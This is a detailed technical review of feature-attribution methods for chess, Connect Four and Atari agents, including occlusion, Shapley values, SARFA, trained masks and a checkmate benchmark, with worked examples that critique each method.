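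Conditional replacement also has a practical problem in chess, because it needs a model of which pieces occur together. Middlegame positions rarely repeat exactly, so if 29 of 30 pieces remain on the board, the only matching position in a database may be the current one. The replacement then puts the missing piece back, and that piece's occlusion score is 0.

### Agents that act with inputs hidden

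Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mainly use conditional replacement to explain agents that learn to act by trial and reward. They describe problems with several alternatives. Retraining an agent on fewer inputs produces a different agent, which may have solved a different problem. A placeholder for "unknown" has no meaning for an agent that wasn't trained with it. Independent replacement can create states that don't exist, and they consider changes in the agent's behaviour in such states uninterpretable.

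They therefore average the agent's action probabilities over the states it visits that match the visible inputs. They prove that no other policy limited to those inputs comes closer to the original behaviour in mean squared error. But one of their examples shows that two policies can behave similarly and still use the inputs differently.

In that example, a car follows two road signs that each give a direction and a distance, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". Either the direction or the distance identifies the junction and so predicts the turn. With both hidden, the average probability of turning right is 1/2. Direction and distance therefore each get a Shapley value of 0.25 for the right turn at the first junction. Suppose the car reads only the direction and turns at random without it. Shapley values based on what this car would do with inputs hidden are 0.5 for direction and 0 for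 distance. Conditional replacement instead gives half of the credit to distance, which the car never uses.

The framework also separates the agent's behaviour from its results. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, so hiding the sign changes the car's behaviour but not its expected reward. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. For the car that reads only the arrow, the expected reward is 9 with the arrow and 4 without it, so direction gets all 5 points of credit for the result.

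*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) measures this effect on results by hiding inputs in one state, letting the agent act, and restoring full information in every other state. The paper contrasts this with explaining the agent's value function, its prediction of future reward. In one tic-tac-toe position, an optimal agent playing X must block a perfect opponent. Every game against this opponent ends in a draw, so the value function predicts a draw whichever squares are hidden, and all nine squares get a Shapley value of 0. But an agent that couldn't see the opponent's two marks might fail to block and lose.

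The opposite error is also possible. In a small grid where the best move is always north, Beechey and colleagues find that the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the predicted reward in one starting square, although hiding that coordinate would change neither the agent's move nor its reward. Similarly, an explanation of a game engine's evaluation can differ from an explanation of how well the engine would play with a piece hidden.

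### What fails on a game board

Emptying a square can make a chess position illegal. Suppose a black bishop shields its king from a white rook, with White to move. Removing the bishop leaves Black in check on White's turn, which the rules forbid. Independent replacement can also produce an illegal position, because filling some squares from another game can put two white kings on the board. Spinnato's SHAP study has to repair illegal boards before the engine scores them.

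A legal board can still be unlike anything in the training data. White's complete army against a bare king is legal, but hardly any serious game reaches it. Training only loosely constrains a network's output on such positions, so v(S) may reflect an accident of training more than anything the network learned about the game. In Go, removing more stones of one colour than of the other can also shift the evaluation by itself.

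Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that explanations can be manipulated if they depend on a model's outputs on unrealistic inputs. Someone can replace the model with another that gives the same outputs on realistic inputs and arbitrary outputs elsewhere. They can then change the explanations almost at will without changing the predictions that users see.

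Off-distribution inputs can also mislead without any manipulation. Wäldchen and colleagues discuss earlier work that searched a photograph for the smallest set of pixels that would keep the label "bird" when the other pixels were random. The chosen pixels outlined a bird's head that was not in the photograph. The search had found a pattern that the classifier accepted as a bird, not the part of the photograph behind the original decision.

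Hammersborg and Strümke object to removing or moving chess pieces for a different reason. Perturbation methods need altered inputs that stay close to the original, and it isn't obvious how to produce these in chess, where changing one piece can change the whole position. This problem is most serious for LIME, whose weights depend on a sensible measure of closeness to the original. It matters less for an occlusion score if the reader treats the score as a comparison with a different position rather than as the piece's contribution to the current one.

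### Connect Four agents trained on partial boards

Wäldchen and colleagues train their agents on partial boards so that such boards are familiar. They use Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. They hide the colour of a disc but never its presence, so an agent can always tell which columns are open. With the same approach in chess, an agent might not be able to tell which moves are legal, because that depends on the type and colour of each piece.

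The network receives three grids of 0s and 1s, which mark the red discs, the blue discs and the empty cells. Hiding a colour means setting that disc's entry to 0 in both colour grids, while the third grid still shows that the cell is occupied. The agents learned by playing against themselves. On every turn, the program hid the colours of a random percentage of the discs. The percentage was always 0 for the agent FI (full information), between 0 and 50 for PI-50 (partial information), and between 0 and 100 for PI-100.

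The researchers tested all three agents with every colour visible. Each agent played 1,000 games at each of three settings against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chooses moves by simulating games. The researchers also took a 41-move game between two perfect players and counted how many of its moves each agent would have chosen.

| Agent | Win rate, 500 simulations | 1,000 simulations | 2,000 simulations | Perfect moves out of 41 |
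|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| PI-50 | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| PI-100 | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

Training on partial boards made agents considerably weaker. PI-50 is still a capable player that none of the researchers managed to beat, and they used it for the main comparison. As they hid more colours, FI fell towards the level of random play, while PI-50 kept an advantage over random play even with no colours visible. But PI-50 is a separate agent, so its explanations don't necessarily apply to FI, the stronger player that someone might have wanted to explain.

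For PI-50, v(S) is the probability of its preferred move when it receives only the colours in S, so it needs no replacement values. Because PI-50 never trained with more than half of the colours hidden, the researchers restricted its Shapley values to orders in which at least half of the other colours come before the disc being scored. These restricted values no longer add up to the whole output. Estimating one to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 samples.

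The scores were checked on 500 boards where PI-50 was at least 90% sure of a winning move. It is reasonable to say that the decision on these boards depended on the three discs that the move completes into a line of four. In at least 75% of the boards, two or more of the three discs with the highest restricted Shapley values were in that line.

Including the boards with more than half of the colours hidden made the scores worse, even for PI-100, which had trained on such boards. PI-100's output was close to random on many of them. Boards with so few visible colours often have no clear best move, and the training did too little to push the agent towards equal probabilities in such cases. Training on partial boards must therefore also give the agent a sensible answer to aim for when it has little information, such as an even chance of winning or an explicit "I don't know".

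In the tournament between explanation methods, each side had a masker and a player. The masker applied its side's explanation method to the move PI-50 would make with full information. It then revealed the colours of the highest-scoring half of the discs, and PI-50 chose a move from that partial board. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation and a method based on Frank-Wolfe optimisation formed the top group. DeepShap approximates Shapley values by passing contributions backwards through the network. Guided Backpropagation also works backwards, but uses modified gradients. The Frank-Wolfe method searches for a small set of colours that preserves the move's probability. Plain gradients, LRP and DeepTaylor were weaker, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did worst. In the separate test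 on winning lines, DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation, plain gradients and LRP all clearly beat the sampled Shapley values, despite having weaker theoretical support.

The ranking measures how well the revealed colours help PI-50 play, which is not quite the same as explaining its move. The masker has seen the full board and knows the intended move, so it can succeed by revealing colours that point to that move for a reason other than PI-50's own. The Frank-Wolfe method often did this. It finished in the top group but was worse than the restricted Shapley values at finding the winning line. The tournament left out occlusion and LIME, so it provides little evidence about how the simplest removal methods compare.

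### Masks trained with a copy of the model

Hammersborg and Strümke train a second network, the masker, to select what the chess network receives, rather than removing pieces from the input of a finished model. The input represents the board as 12 grids, one for each type and colour of piece, with 768 entries in all. The masker assigns each entry a probability of being kept. During training, a random draw keeps each entry with that probability and deletes it otherwise, and the chess network predicts moves from what remains.

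Both networks train together to minimise the prediction error plus a small penalty proportional to the sum of the 768 probabilities. If the penalty were 0.01 per entry, for example, showing a knight with certainty would lower the total only if it reduced the prediction error by more than 0.01. A larger penalty gives sparser masks but usually reduces accuracy. Keeping or deleting an entry is a sudden step with no useful slope, so the training uses an approximate slope instead. Many combinations of networks were unstable in training, and the researchers had to use a smaller masker and a lower learning rate.

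Training a strong chess network from scratch takes millions of games, so the researchers started with a trained model. They recorded the probability it gave to every move in many positions, then trained a new network to reproduce those probabilities from masked boards. This guarantees that the new network never receives an entry that the masker deleted. As in the Connect Four study, masked boards are also familiar to the network because it trained on them.

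The guarantee applies to the copy, which had to use as few pieces as possible. The original model received the whole board and had no such constraint. Two networks can choose the same move using different pieces, so even perfect agreement on moves would not show that the original depended on the pieces shown in the mask. The paper also gives no figure for how often the copy and the original agree. The masks are therefore better evidence of which pieces are enough to predict the original's moves than of which pieces the original used.

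Even for the copy, a deleted piece may still matter. In one mate-in-one puzzle, the mask gave low importance to the black king, the piece to be mated. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the network could infer the king's location from a nearby rook, because the two often stand together in that arrangement. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose sharply. In another puzzle, the mask gave very low importance to the bishop that had to make the winning move, and the copy apparently failed to find the move.

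The guarantee also has a gap. The masker receives the whole board, so its choice of what to show can carry information about what it hides. For instance, it could learn to show a certain pawn only when a hidden knight is on a certain square. The chess network could then infer the knight's position from whether the pawn is shown. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that the penalty may lead the networks to obscure information instead of removing it.

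### How far the scores can move

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on how much removal-based scores can differ between a model and a close copy. They measure the total difference as the square root of the sum of squared differences across the scores for d inputs. For occlusion, Shapley and Banzhaf scores, this total is at most 2√d times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. With 30 inputs and outputs that never differ by more than 0.01, the total difference is at most 0.11, and no single score differs by more than 0.02.

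The replacement rule determines where the models have to agree. Under conditional replacement, the bound depends only on realistic inputs. With a fixed baseline or independent replacement, it depends on all possible inputs, including half-empty boards, so a copy that imitates an engine on ordinary games may give very different scores when pieces are deleted. The bound uses the largest difference between the models, not the average, so one position on which they disagree completely is enough to make it useless. It covers scores computed by removing inputs but not trained masks, so it can't show that explanations of Hammersborg and Strümke's copy apply to the original.

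A second theorem compares the scores for two inputs to the same model. Let L be the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. With a fixed baseline or independent replacement, the scores for x and x′ differ by at most

2√d × L × (distance between x and x′)

This bound is informative for smooth models but can be uninformative for chess. Suppose the output is a winning probability and each entry on the board is 0 or 1, so any two different boards are at least 1 apart. If removing one piece can change the output from 0 to 1, then L is at least 1, and the bound for any two different boards is at least 2√d. But every score lies between −1 and 1, so a list of d scores can never change by more than 2√d. For a function that jumps at some threshold of a continuous input, L is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

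Conditional replacement makes the bound looser still. L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest size of the output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing inputs changes with the ones that remain. In the language containing only 00 and 11, changing the kept symbol from 0 to 1 always changes the missing symbol, so M is at least 1. Strict rules link inputs this way. Conditional replacement is safer when someone changes the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs, but its guarantee is weaker when the input changes.

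Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. They show on wine-quality data and handwritten digits that scores become more stable when training penalises large weights, which tends to make the model smoother. Smoothing the model is a sensible remedy when a tiny change to a photograph alters its explanation. It is less suitable for chess, where moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss and a good evaluation has to change just as abruptly.

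## Removing chess pieces to explain moves and evaluations

The most direct way to find out what a piece contributes is to take it off the board and see how much the evaluation changes. Stockfish has a command that does this for every piece except the kings. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, describes the code change that added the command and summarizes the method as "remove-piece, evaluate, put-piece". In the 2026 source code, Stockfish still removes a piece, runs the evaluation network on the remaining board, subtracts the result from the evaluation of the complete board, and puts the piece back before removing the next.

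These piece values are occlusion scores, with an empty square as the replacement. The network evaluates each board in one pass, without searching through moves, so the values can miss the importance of a piece that matters only in a combination several moves deep. Lichess' *The REAL value of chess pieces* presents a browser tool that makes the same comparison but uses a search to evaluate the boards.

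The example position in Sobczyk's note has 23 pieces besides the kings, with Black to move, and the network puts White 1.54 pawns ahead. A positive occlusion score means that the piece raises White's evaluation. White's queen scores +12.4 and Black's queen −5.04. All 23 scores add up to about 16.2 pawns in White's favour, more than ten times the network's evaluation, because occlusion scores need not add up to the evaluation.

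Black's pawn on h4 has a value of +1.17, as if it were helping White. The pawn stands between Black's rook on h5 and the white king on h1. Without it, the rook would be giving check on Black's turn, which is illegal. The code evaluates that board anyway, so the +1.17 comes from comparing a legal position with an illegal one. A player who trusted the number might try to get rid of a useful pawn. One reader in a chess.com thread about these tables, *piece values NNUE of Stockfish 15.1*, could not see how the numbers could be values.

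### From evaluations to moves

Piece values concern how good a position is. To explain why an agent chose a particular move, Puri and colleagues started from two methods for Atari video games.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much this changes V, the agent's estimate of its future reward, and the logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into a probability for each action.

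value score = ½ × (V before − V after)²

policy score = ½ × sum over all actions of (logit before − logit after)²

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, paint over a whole object with the background colour. They measure Q(a), the agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action a now, for the action it chose:

object score = Q(a) before − Q(a) after

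An object's score is positive if the object helps the agent and negative if it harms the agent. Greydanus and colleagues square the differences, which removes this distinction. To test whether people could read the object scores, Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants clips of Ms. Pacman and asked whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. The participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

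Puri and colleagues applied both methods to chess by removing pieces instead of blurring pixels. In the position where White's bishop moves to b6, protected by a knight, both methods highlight the uninvolved white queen, because removing the queen lowers V and Q for every move. Removing a black pawn on c6 causes a different problem, because it leaves the value of the bishop move unchanged but makes another move, bishop to b4, more attractive.

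An example with invented numbers reproduces all these effects. Suppose the engine has three legal moves, with values 2, 1 and 0, and plays the first. Let V be the value of the best move, and treat the move values as logits. Removing the knight lowers only the chosen move's value, removing the queen lowers every move's value by 1, and removing the pawn raises the second move's value by 2.

| Piece removed | Move values afterwards | Object score | Value score | Policy score, logits | Policy score, probabilities |
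|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.19 |

The value score is the same for all three pieces, even though removing the pawn raises V and removing the queen or knight lowers it. The queen's object score is half the knight's, but the object score handles the pawn correctly because it uses only the chosen move's value.

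The policy score depends on whether it is computed from logits or probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because they gave sharper maps, whereas Puri and colleagues write the formula with probabilities. Removing the queen lowers every move's logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the queen scores 1.5 with logits and 0 with probabilities. With probabilities, the main problem is the pawn, which scores slightly more than the knight.

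### Specificity and relevance

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, propose a score that should be high for the knight and low for both the queen and the pawn. The method first converts the move values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / sum of exp(Q) over all moves

Specificity is Δp, the drop in the chosen move's softmax probability when a piece is removed. If the removal changes every move's value by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so the queen doesn't score highly just because removing it lowers the value of all moves.

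Relevance is high when the removal does not disturb the balance among the other moves. To measure it, SARFA leaves out the chosen move and converts the remaining values into shares in the same way. It then compares the shares q before the removal with the shares q′ after it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they move apart:

D = sum over the other moves of q′ × ln(q′ / q)

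K = 1 / (1 + D)

The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, an average that is low if either number is low:

SARFA score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In the example, the chosen move starts with a share of 0.67.

| Piece removed | Share afterwards | Δp | D | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Queen | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

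The queen's score falls to zero, but the pawn scores nearly as much as the knight. Setting K to 1 removes the relevance term and would give the pawn 0.58, so the term lowers its score by only 0.03.

The penalty is larger if the removal turns a poor move into the best one. If the values become 2, 1 and 3, the score is 0.48. There is no penalty if every alternative improves by the same amount. If the values become 2, 3 and 2, the gap between the other two moves stays the same, so K is 1 and the score is 0.62, the same as the knight's. SARFA can't distinguish a removal that lowers the chosen move's value from one that raises all the others equally, because the shares depend only on the differences between moves.

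SARFA scores also depend on the units of the move values. In centipawns, the same three moves are worth 200, 100 and 0, and the softmax function gives nearly the whole share to the best move. The knight and the pawn then both score almost exactly 1, while the queen still scores 0. The formulas don't specify a unit, so SARFA maps from two engines are comparable only if the engines' values are on the same scale.

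Puri and colleagues' published map of the real position leaves the pawn unmarked, so the method can work better than it does with these invented values. It is also debatable whether the pawn should score low. The pawn is a distraction if the question is whether the bishop is safe on b6, but it helps explain why White prefers b6 to b4, because b4 is a worse square while the pawn is on c6.

The method compares only moves that are legal both before and after a piece is removed, so it can't score the bishop that plays Bb6. Puri and colleagues also skip any removal that leaves an illegal position. This excludes any piece that shields its king when the other side is to move, and such pieces are often central to the tactic. If removing a piece makes the chosen move more attractive, Δp is negative and the harmonic mean no longer works as an average.

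A SARFA score is specific to one move, unlike an evaluation score. Puri and colleagues show this with saliency maps for the three best moves in a single position. The maps highlight a pawn on g7 only for a queen move to d4, which protects the pawn.

The maps still leave much of the explanation to the reader. In another of the paper's positions, Black sacrifices a rook on d4. White's queen has to guard both a rook on a5 and the pawn on g2, where Black threatens mate. Once White recaptures on d4, a black bishop can attack both the queen and the rook, and the queen can't meet all the threats. The map highlights the pieces involved but doesn't show that the queen has to guard both the rook and the pawn.

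### When two pieces do the same job

Suppose White has two knights and either one could protect the bishop on b6. If we remove one knight, the other still protects the bishop and the move values stay at 2, 1 and 0, so each knight gets a SARFA score of 0. The methods of Greydanus and Iyer also give each knight 0. If we remove both knights, the values become 0, 1 and 0, and the pair scores 0.62. This is an OR of two inputs, and no formula can detect it from boards that lack only one piece.

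Puri and colleagues acknowledge that scoring pieces independently can produce incorrect maps, and suggest removing several at once in future work. Shapley values are one way to do this. If the output is the chosen move's share, each knight has a Shapley value of 0.23. But as with AND and OR, this value would be the same if the bishop needed both knights instead of either one. Removing one piece at a time distinguishes the two cases.

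An Atari example may involve the same kind of redundancy. Greydanus and colleagues found that when the ball approached their Pong agent, blurring the ball hardly affected the agent's policy. They suggest that the agent gives the ball little attention at that moment because its path is predictable. But they blur only the current frame, and the agent retains information from earlier ones. If those frames show where the ball is heading, the current frame adds little, and the ball's score can be near zero even though the agent's decision depends on the ball.

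### Evidence from players and experts

Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people solve chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues gave 40 players 15 puzzles, each with one correct move, and showed each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. An earlier version of the paper describes 15 players, rated between 1600 and 2000, and ten puzzles. The percentages solved in the two versions are as follows, with the average times from the earlier one:

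| Map | Solved, final version | Solved, earlier version | Average time, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 72.41% | 53.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 37.48% | 60.2 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 59.51% | 59.8 seconds |

The final text still describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map. That fits the earlier result of 59.51% but contradicts the later 24.60%, so the sentence is probably left over from the earlier version.

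The results for no map and for SARFA are the same to two decimal places in both versions, although the numbers of players and puzzles changed, which is harder to explain. The strength of the evidence for the main result depends on which study size produced it. If the answers were split evenly among the four conditions, the larger study would have about 150 answers in each, and the gap of 16 percentage points would be nearly three standard errors. The smaller study would have about 37 in each, and the same gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Even the estimate of nearly three standard errors is somewhat high, because it treats several answers from the same player as independent.

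Puri and colleagues also claim a 31% time saving "over existing approaches", but in the earlier table that is roughly the saving compared with no map. The saving compared with the older maps is about 12%.

If the improvement in accuracy is real, it shows that the maps make good hints. The method computes each map from the engine's chosen move, which in these puzzles is the solution, so highlighting the pieces involved narrows the search. Marking only the piece to move would probably help too, but it would explain very little. The older maps may have hurt players in the final study by drawing their attention to the wrong part of the board. The study measures whether a map points towards the right move, which a map can do without showing how the engine found it.

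In a second test, Puri and colleagues asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and kept the pieces that at least two of them marked. SARFA agreed with these labels better than the older methods. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, so a piece the experts marked outscored one they didn't mark about 92% of the time. The harmonic mean of specificity and relevance gave better agreement than either alone, or than their arithmetic mean, geometric mean or minimum.

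This is good evidence that SARFA finds the pieces that strong players consider important. It is weaker evidence that SARFA explains Stockfish's choices, which may depend on factors no expert would think of. Puzzles also suit the method because a combination with only one correct first move tends to need every piece involved, much as AND needs every input, and removing one piece at a time works well in such cases. Quiet positions would be a harder test because several pieces can share a defensive duty.

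The researchers also tested the maps' stability by removing one random piece that the experts had left unmarked and, separately, one that SARFA had rated unimportant. The area under the curve stayed at 0.92 in both tests. If a low-scoring piece had a backup, removing it should make the backup important and change the map. The result suggests that such pairs were uncommon in these puzzles, or that a single random removal seldom hit one. A few maps could also have changed completely without much effect on the average over 100 puzzles.

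### Shapley values for pieces

Spinnato uses SHAP to explain the evaluation of a position rather than the choice of a move. As before, v(S) is White's winning probability with only the kings and the pieces in S on the board. Spinnato runs Stockfish 17.1 for five seconds on the original position and a tenth of a second on each altered board, so part of a piece's score can come from the difference in search time. For example, if the engine needs a second to find a combination, its evaluation of the original position includes that combination, but its evaluations of the altered boards may miss similar ones.

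When the engine rejects a board as illegal, Spinnato gives the move to the other side and tries again. If the board is still illegal, he assigns it a winning probability of 0.5. Stockfish's own table instead evaluates illegal boards as they stand, and SARFA skips them. Spinnato's repairs affect the scores. Changing whose turn it is can change the evaluation by itself. And if both kings are in check, the board is illegal whoever is to move, so it counts as a draw even if White has an extra queen.

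The smallest example in Spinnato's paper has only three pieces besides the kings: white rooks on e4 and e3, and a black queen on c6. It is possible to list the whole value function:

| Pieces on the board with the kings | White's winning probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.500 |
| rook e4 | 0.983 |
| rook e3 | 0.980 |
| queen | 0.017 |
| both rooks | 0.997 |
| rook e4 and queen | 0.277 |
| rook e3 and queen | 0.283 |
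| all three | 0.500 |

The Shapley values are +0.28 for each rook and −0.56 for the queen. They add up to 0 because the full position and the bare kings both have a probability of 0.5. The occlusion scores are about +0.22 for each rook and −0.50 for the queen.

The rook on e4 adds 0.48 to a board with only the kings, because a single rook is enough to win there. It adds 0.26 when only the queen is also present, 0.02 when only the other rook is, and 0.22 when both are. The Shapley value weights the kings-only board and the actual position by one third each, and the other two boards by one sixth each. More than half of the rook's Shapley value of 0.28 therefore comes from the kings-only board. This is a reasonable way to divide up the evaluation, but it reflects little of what the rook is doing against this queen.

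This matters for the examples Spinnato uses to show that the scores make chess sense. In one, a white rook on b2 scores 0.56 for White, while a black rook on b5, hemmed in by pawns, scores only 0.32 for Black. He attributes the gap to the black rook's lack of mobility. He also gives two endgames. In the one where the bishop is the better piece, it scores 0.36 and the knight scores 0.26. In the one where the knight is better, it scores 0.40 and the bishop scores 0.27.

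In all three positions, however, the higher score belongs to the winning side. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the evaluation and 0.5. In the rook example, White's winning probability is 0.975, so the scores for White's pieces must outweigh those for Black's by 0.475 in total, whether or not a rook is trapped. The gap of 0.24 between the rooks' scores could reflect their mobility, White's general advantage, or both. Moving the black rook to an open file and recomputing the scores would help separate these explanations.

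The Shapley value is also poorly suited to detecting a trap that depends on several pawns at once, because many of the boards it averages over lack some of those pawns and leave the rook free to move.

Comparing pieces on the same side avoids the problem with the winning side. In another position, a white bishop on f3 pins Black's queen to its king. The queen scores 0.23 for Black, less than Black's rook at 0.27, although a queen is normally worth much more than a rook. The bishop scores 0.41, second only to White's queen. Spinnato suggests that this pattern could help a novice notice the pin. It might, but the player would still have to work out why the queen's score is so low.

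The repair rule may affect the result for the "self-blocking pawn", a white pawn on f4 that scores about −0.16, meaning it hurts White. Spinnato explains that without the pawn, White would have checkmate on several of the altered boards. The pawn stands between White's rook on f3 and the black king on f7, so removing it opens a line of attack. If it is White's turn, the resulting check makes the board illegal, and the repair rule gives the move to Black. On some boards the check may also be mate. The score would then combine the effect of opening the file with the effect of changing the turn. Spinnato notes that White may not be able to use the idea in the actual game.

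To compare engines, Spinnato takes a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. With Stockfish, the white rook on f6 scores 0.41 and Black's queen on h8 scores 0.30 for Black, while with Leela both score 0.35. Spinnato considers this the engines' largest disagreement about individual pieces. The position has 16 pieces besides the kings, so removing them in every combination gives 65,536 possible boards, of which the method evaluates at most 10,000. Differences of 0.05 or 0.06 may therefore be partly due to sampling, and repeating the calculation with new samples would show how much. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces, which takes around five minutes on a laptop, but middlegame positions usually have more.

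Spinnato warns that the scores do not show which piece a player should move or exchange. He recommends them as teaching aids for building intuition, but he has not yet tested them with learners.

### Why a move and its evaluation need different scores

As Spinnato points out, SARFA is meant to explain decisions, while his own method explains evaluations. A piece can matter for one and not the other. In the example with three moves, removing the queen lowers the value of the position from 2 to 1 but doesn't change the preference for the chosen move. Suppose removing another piece changes the values from 2, 1 and 0 to 0, 2 and 0. The best move is still worth 2, so the piece's occlusion score for the evaluation is 0. But the engine now plays a different move, and the piece's SARFA score for the original move is 0.70. This can happen when a piece supports one winning plan and a second plan is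 just as good without it.

The difference is especially important in puzzles. One of Spinnato's positions has a winning probability of 0.999, and a white knight on a7 scores only 0.02. He concludes that a player looking for the quickest mate can ignore the knight. But without the knight, White would still have a queen, a rook and a pawn on the seventh rank against a single rook, and would almost certainly win. So we should expect the knight to score low whether or not the quickest mate needs it, because a mate in a few moves and a slow win have nearly the same winning probability.

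Neither method can score a king, because neither can remove one. Spinnato illustrates this limitation of his method with a position from a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, in which the best move is a quiet king move to g1. His method scores every piece except the two kings, so it gives no score to the piece that makes the best move.

To test whether the knight is necessary for the mate, we would have to remove it and check whether the same moves still give checkmate. The output would be yes or no, and for a mate in one, the rules of chess alone determine which is correct.

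## Tests in which the rules supply the answer

A program can find which pieces are necessary for a checkmate by removing each one in turn and recording whether the position is still checkmate. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) did this for millions of positions and compared the results with scores from common explanation methods.

### A benchmark made from checkmates

Mücke and Pfahler collected 30 million random positions from Lichess games of May 2021, split almost equally between positions with no check, positions with check but not mate, and checkmates. They trained a neural network to tell the three classes apart, and it classified 99.02% of 10,000 new positions correctly. A short program could do this without error, so the network has no practical use, but the rules of chess provide a reference for judging explanations of its answers.

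The reference is a mask that marks certain squares:

| Class | Squares in the mask |
|---|---|
| No check | every square that the opponent attacks |
| Check | the start and end squares of every legal move |
| Checkmate | every piece whose removal ends the mate |

The researchers call these masks "near ground truth" because other masks would be equally valid. To compare a method with a mask, they take its largest absolute score on each square and measure how far the resulting map is from the mask. One of their measures, the correlation distance, is 1 minus the correlation. It is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 when the map and the mask are unrelated. These are the averages for two of the methods:

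| Class | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | 0.0485 | 0.3005 |
| Check | 0.6233 | 0.5767 |
| No check | 1.0163 | 1.0465 |

The result for occlusion, the simplest method, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95 on checkmate, but this test favors occlusion. The checkmate mask marks each piece whose removal alone would end the mate, so the mask is itself produced by occlusion, using the rules instead of the network. If a network followed the rules perfectly and output 1 for mate and 0 otherwise, its occlusion scores would equal the mask in every position.

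The low distance therefore shows that the network's classifications of boards with one piece missing are close to those that follow from the rules, but it is not evidence that occlusion explains a mate better than other methods do.

Occlusion's close match with the masks helps to interpret one of the paper's examples. A black queen on h5 gives mate, a black pawn on f4 guards one of the white king's escape squares, and White's own pawn on g2 blocks another. Four gradient-based methods highlight the king and the queen but give the two pawns low scores. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the methods may pick up the link between a nearby queen and mate but miss the subtler rules. But if the network generally ignored such pawns, removing them would leave its output unchanged, and occlusion could not match the masks so closely. The low pawn scores are therefore probably due more to the gradient-based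 methods than to the network.

### Two guards that the mask leaves out

In one chess position, Black has a king on g8 and pawns on f7 and g7, and a white rook gives check from e8. The rook also covers f8 and h8, so the only possible escape is h7. A white bishop on d3 and a second white rook on h1 both guard h7. The only other piece is White's king, on b1.

This is checkmate, and it needs the rook on e8, both pawns and at least one of the two pieces guarding h7, the bishop and the rook on h1. If we remove either guard, the other still covers h7. The mask omits both guards, although the king escapes if we remove both. In the table, v(S) is 1 for checkmate and 0 otherwise, and the kings always stay on the board.

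| Piece | Mask | Occlusion score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook on e8 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Pawn on f7 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Pawn on g7 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Bishop on d3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Rook on h1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Over the 64 squares, the correlation distance from the mask is 0 for the occlusion scores and 0.01 for the Shapley values, which score slightly worse because they give the guards some credit. A map that marked all five pieces equally would have a distance of 0.24. The benchmark therefore scores a map that omits both guards better than one that shows every piece involved in the mate. Counting how many of the ten million checkmates contain such a pair of guards would show how much this matters in practice.

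### What the distances reward

The masks for the other two classes have different problems. The no-check mask covers every square the opponent attacks, many of which are empty. Occlusion always scores empty squares 0, and so does Integrated Gradients if its baseline is an empty board. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation can give empty squares other scores, and their correlation distances for this class are slightly better, at 0.92 and 0.95.

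The check mask leaves out the piece giving check unless a legal move can capture it. Removing that piece usually ends the check, so an explanation that correctly highlights it can score worse. The distances of 0.62 and 1.02 are therefore weak evidence of how well occlusion explains the network's answers.

The ranking of methods also changes with the distance measure. Euclidean distance squares the gap between the map and the mask on each square, adds up the squares and takes the root. Chebyshev distance is the largest gap on any one square. For checkmate, the averages are as follows, where Guided Grad-CAM is a method that combines gradients with the activity of one layer of the network:

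| Method | Correlation distance | Chebyshev distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.05 | 6.70 | 10.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, first layer | 0.41 | 2.12 | 3.01 |

Occlusion comes first by correlation and last of these three by the other measures. The rankings differ because of scale, since the mask contains only 0s and 1s, while the scores are in the units of the network's output. If a method gives 8 to every piece in the mask and 0 to every other square, its correlation with the mask is perfect, but its Chebyshev distance is 7. A blank map, with 0 on every square, would have a Chebyshev distance of 1 and beat every method in the table.

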